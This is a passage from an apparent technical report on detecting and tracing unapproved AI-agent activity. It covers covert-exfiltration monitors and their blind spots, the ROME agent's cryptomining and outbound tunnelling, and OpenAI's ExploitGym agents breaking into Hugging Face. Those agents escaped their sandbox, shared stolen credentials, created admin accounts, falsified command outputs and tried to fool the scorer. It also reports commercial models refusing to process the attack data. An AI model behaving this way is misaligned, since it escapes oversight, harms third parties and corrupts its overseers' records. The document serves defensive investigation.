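| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
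| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest answers contained more wrong tokens at wide gaps, which made exfiltration harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that tiny rounding differences change which experts the model uses, but four models are too few to establish that.

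The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of honest answers per model. The streams were random resamples of a much smaller set of answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as during calibration. Users' questions change all the time, so a commercial service would have to recalibrate regularly.

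For comparison, the researchers applied the 2025 classes with an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule flagged at least 98% of honest streams, because rounding differences occasionally produced a low-ranking token. It never caught the thief who did not know the seed, because he used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which count as suspicious at worst. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the earlier work, which did not propose an alarm at the first token. It also doesn't undermine the limit on leaked information, which already counts suspicious tokens as leaks.

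The leaks that the monitor missed are too slow to matter much for stealing weights. At four bytes per token, the service in the example sends a million tokens a second. At 0.030 hidden bits per token, leaking 1 terabyte would take more than eight years. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the average length in the test. If the verification server re-ran 1% of all answers, there would be about a three-in-four chance that it picked none of those 30.

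In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Its main purpose is to detect a tampered or substituted model, but it relies on records of what the servers sent, similar to those used to detect theft. While building it, the company began to cryptographically sign all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault.

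Re-running answers does not detect a message hidden by the model itself. The check compares a server's output with what the model and seed should produce. If the model's own scores favoured words that carried a hidden message, a re-run would produce the same words and the outputs would match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their protection. A developer worried about its own models would have to limit what they can read, so that a model answering users has no access to keys, passwords or its own weight files.

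## Tracing an alarm to its cause

An alarm shows only that a measurement differed from its expected value. If a GPU draws power with no scheduled job, the cause could be an agent's private work, an outside hacker, a colleague's test that bypassed the scheduler or a faulty sensor. The developer has to trace the alarm to a particular job, then find out who or what started it. Two real incidents show how developers have gone about this. In both, AI agents did unapproved work on their own developers' machines.

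### The order of work

1. Preserve the records. Staff should copy the firewall, scheduler, login and agent logs to storage that no agent can reach. They should do this before restarting anything, because a restart can erase a sandbox's local files. Pausing a suspicious job and cutting off its network access destroys less evidence than deleting it.
2. Align the clocks. Some events appear in two logs, such as the moment a job opens a connection. The time difference between the two entries gives a correction for the rest.
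3. Match the alarm to the jobs and agent sessions that were active on that machine at that time.
4. Rule out faults and outside intruders. Staff should check the reading against a second instrument, look for recent maintenance or configuration changes, and search for logins or incoming connections that preceded the activity.
5. Read the logs of the remaining sessions, including the agents' commands and written reasoning. This comes last because the logs can be very long. Many transcripts from the July 2026 incident ran to millions of tokens.

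The matching step is difficult on a large cluster. Suppose 10,000 agents each run a command every 30 seconds, and the clocks agree to within 12 seconds either way. About 8,000 commands then match the time of a single alarm. If the alarm also includes the server's name, and that server hosts 50 agents, about 40 commands match.

Repeated alarms narrow the list further. A job that runs 10% of the time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active at three unrelated moments, so about 10 out of 10,000 such jobs would match three alarms by chance, and probably none would match five.

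One agent session can also leave traces on several machines. The agent's model usually runs on GPUs that serve many agents at once, while its commands run in a sandbox elsewhere. Staff therefore need the inference server's request log to trace a power alarm from the shared GPUs, and the sandbox's records to trace a network alarm.

Ruling out an intruder is harder when the intruder may also be an AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists signs of an AI-driven attack, including parallel execution, repeated actions and invented entries in logs. These signs help distinguish an AI from a human attacker, but they don't help determine whether the AI is the developer's own agent or someone else's.

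### The ROME incident

ROME is an AI agent for programming and similar tasks. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted tasks in sandboxes, and the training software rewarded success. Their paper, *Let It Flow*, describes how they discovered that the agent was doing unapproved work.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected badly configured limits on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

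But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and its records of the agent's training episodes. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs contained the commands that had led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened an outbound tunnel to an external address, which could have let someone outside control the server despite a block on incoming connections. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency. No task prompt had asked for any of this.

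Network telemetry raised the alarm. In its account of the incident, the team mentions no readings of GPU utilisation, power or temperature. The "system telemetry" it used for its comparison may have included some, but the team does not list its contents or explain how it confirmed the mining. Hardware counters can reveal mining in laboratory tests, so a GPU detector might have worked here too.

However, this kind of training loads GPUs very unevenly. They are busy when a new round of episodes begins, but many have little to do while the last few long episodes finish. A miner running in those gaps might not have stood out in utilisation figures.

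The account also omits the dates, the number of GPUs, the amount mined and the number of episodes. It does not explain how the agent's code got past the proxy that was supposed to control each sandbox's outgoing traffic, or how the code reached the GPUs.

There is good evidence that the activity came through the agent, but less that the agent acted spontaneously. After the incident, the team built safety tests that hid malicious instructions in code repositories and tools, so it knew that outsiders can steer an agent this way. But it also does not mention checking whether ROME had read such instructions or installed a software package containing a miner. In either case, the logs would still have shown the agent running the commands.

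### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they used an internal server for software packages as a message board and a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

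Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each early probe was too weak on its own to trigger escalation.

The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July at 16:07 UTC. The last action Hugging Face recovered was on Monday at 14:14, about 46 hours later. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

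OpenAI had received several earlier signs, as its own technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff observed | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response did not yet understand the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert about a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
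| 4–5 July | The package server failed under heavy agent activity | They found that agents had administrator access, fixed the known flaws and let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual calls to identity services | Responders traced the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests |
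| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

The credentials connected the two investigations, because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to get them revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its records. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran a command at Hugging Face and 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

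Even on 19 July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests, from the alert at 12:03 UTC until 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

None of the alerts OpenAI describes came from a GPU or power reading. The overloaded package server was the closest thing to a resource measurement, and it led staff to discover a serious compromise. GPU readings would probably have looked normal, because the GPUs were running the declared model for an approved test with large computing budgets.

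Traffic volume might not have revealed much either. One file that the agents brought into OpenAI's environment was 731 megabytes, about 0.2% of a day's traffic for a service that sends 350 gigabytes daily. A record of destinations would have been more useful, because the sandboxes had no permission to reach Hugging Face directly.

### Reconstructing who did what, and why

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by matching its own platform logs with logs that the agents had left on another company's server. It inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The recorded actions were also consistent with a different aim. Greenblatt and two METR colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning as well, found that most of the agents were trying to learn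 how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

An outside inspector would be in much the same position as Hugging Face. Measurements might show that a machine had done undeclared work, but the operator would hold the records that connect the work to a person or an agent.

Even with access to OpenAI's records, matching messages to agents took considerable effort. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 12:00 at entry 100 and 12:10 at entry 200, the investigators would estimate 12:05 for entry 150.

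They tested this on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The typical error is probably larger, because the test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times. This precision was enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted days, but it would not be enough to match a one-second burst of GPU activity to a particular command.

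The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to trace each one to the exact action that wrote it. They succeeded for 93. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later set included any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. Other investigators could use the same check, since if they collect records based only on what they already suspect, they may miss most of the people or agents involved.

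AI tools made the volume of records manageable but introduced errors. Hugging Face analysed its logs in hours instead of days, using an open-weight model because commercial models refused to process the attack data. Greenblatt and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A developer would do better to prepare a different model for this work in advance.

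After identifying the agents, investigators still need to find out why they behaved this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, which sometimes rewarded both. Impossible tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

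### Linking every job to an identity

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server, so a log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents then found ways to use the server without logging in.

Separate credentials are necessary for tracing an alarm to its cause but not sufficient, because a credential in a log identifies an account, not necessarily who used it. The agents shared stolen credentials with one another, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

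A developer should give each agent session its own short-lived credential and have equipment outside the sandbox add the session's number to every connection. The scheduler should link that number to the model version, the task, the machine and the person who launched the job. Staff could then trace an alarm from a machine to a session, and then to the person who launched it. If the credential and the machine pointed to different sessions, that would be a sign that the credential had been stolen.

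### Keeping records that an agent cannot falsify

The agents could edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the transcripts separately. Greenblatt found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry in them. But in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), some command results were already false when they were recorded, because the agents had tampered with the software that reported them.

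OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

Secure storage cannot correct a record that was false when it arrived. Staff need a second record from equipment that the agent does not control, and telemetry is well suited to this. If a transcript shows a sandbox waiting while the firewall records a large transfer from it, the transcript is probably wrong. Power readings could provide a similar check for a GPU reserved for one job.

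Old records can also help an intruder. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the package server. Staff should copy such files for the investigation, then remove them from any system that agents can reach.

### Doubting the innocent explanation

In June, responders correctly traced the network scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate, but they let the test continue. The ROME team made more progress because the alerts kept coming back and its first explanations did not account for the pattern. Someone on each investigation should be assigned to ask what evidence would disprove the innocent explanation and whether anyone has looked for it.

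OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also estimates that its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

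Pausing by default is practical only if false alarms are rare. If staff had to investigate 100 false alarms a day, at 30 minutes each, the work would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time shifts. A developer could pause by default only when two independent sources support an alert, such as when a server violates a firewall rule and its GPUs are busy with no job scheduled.
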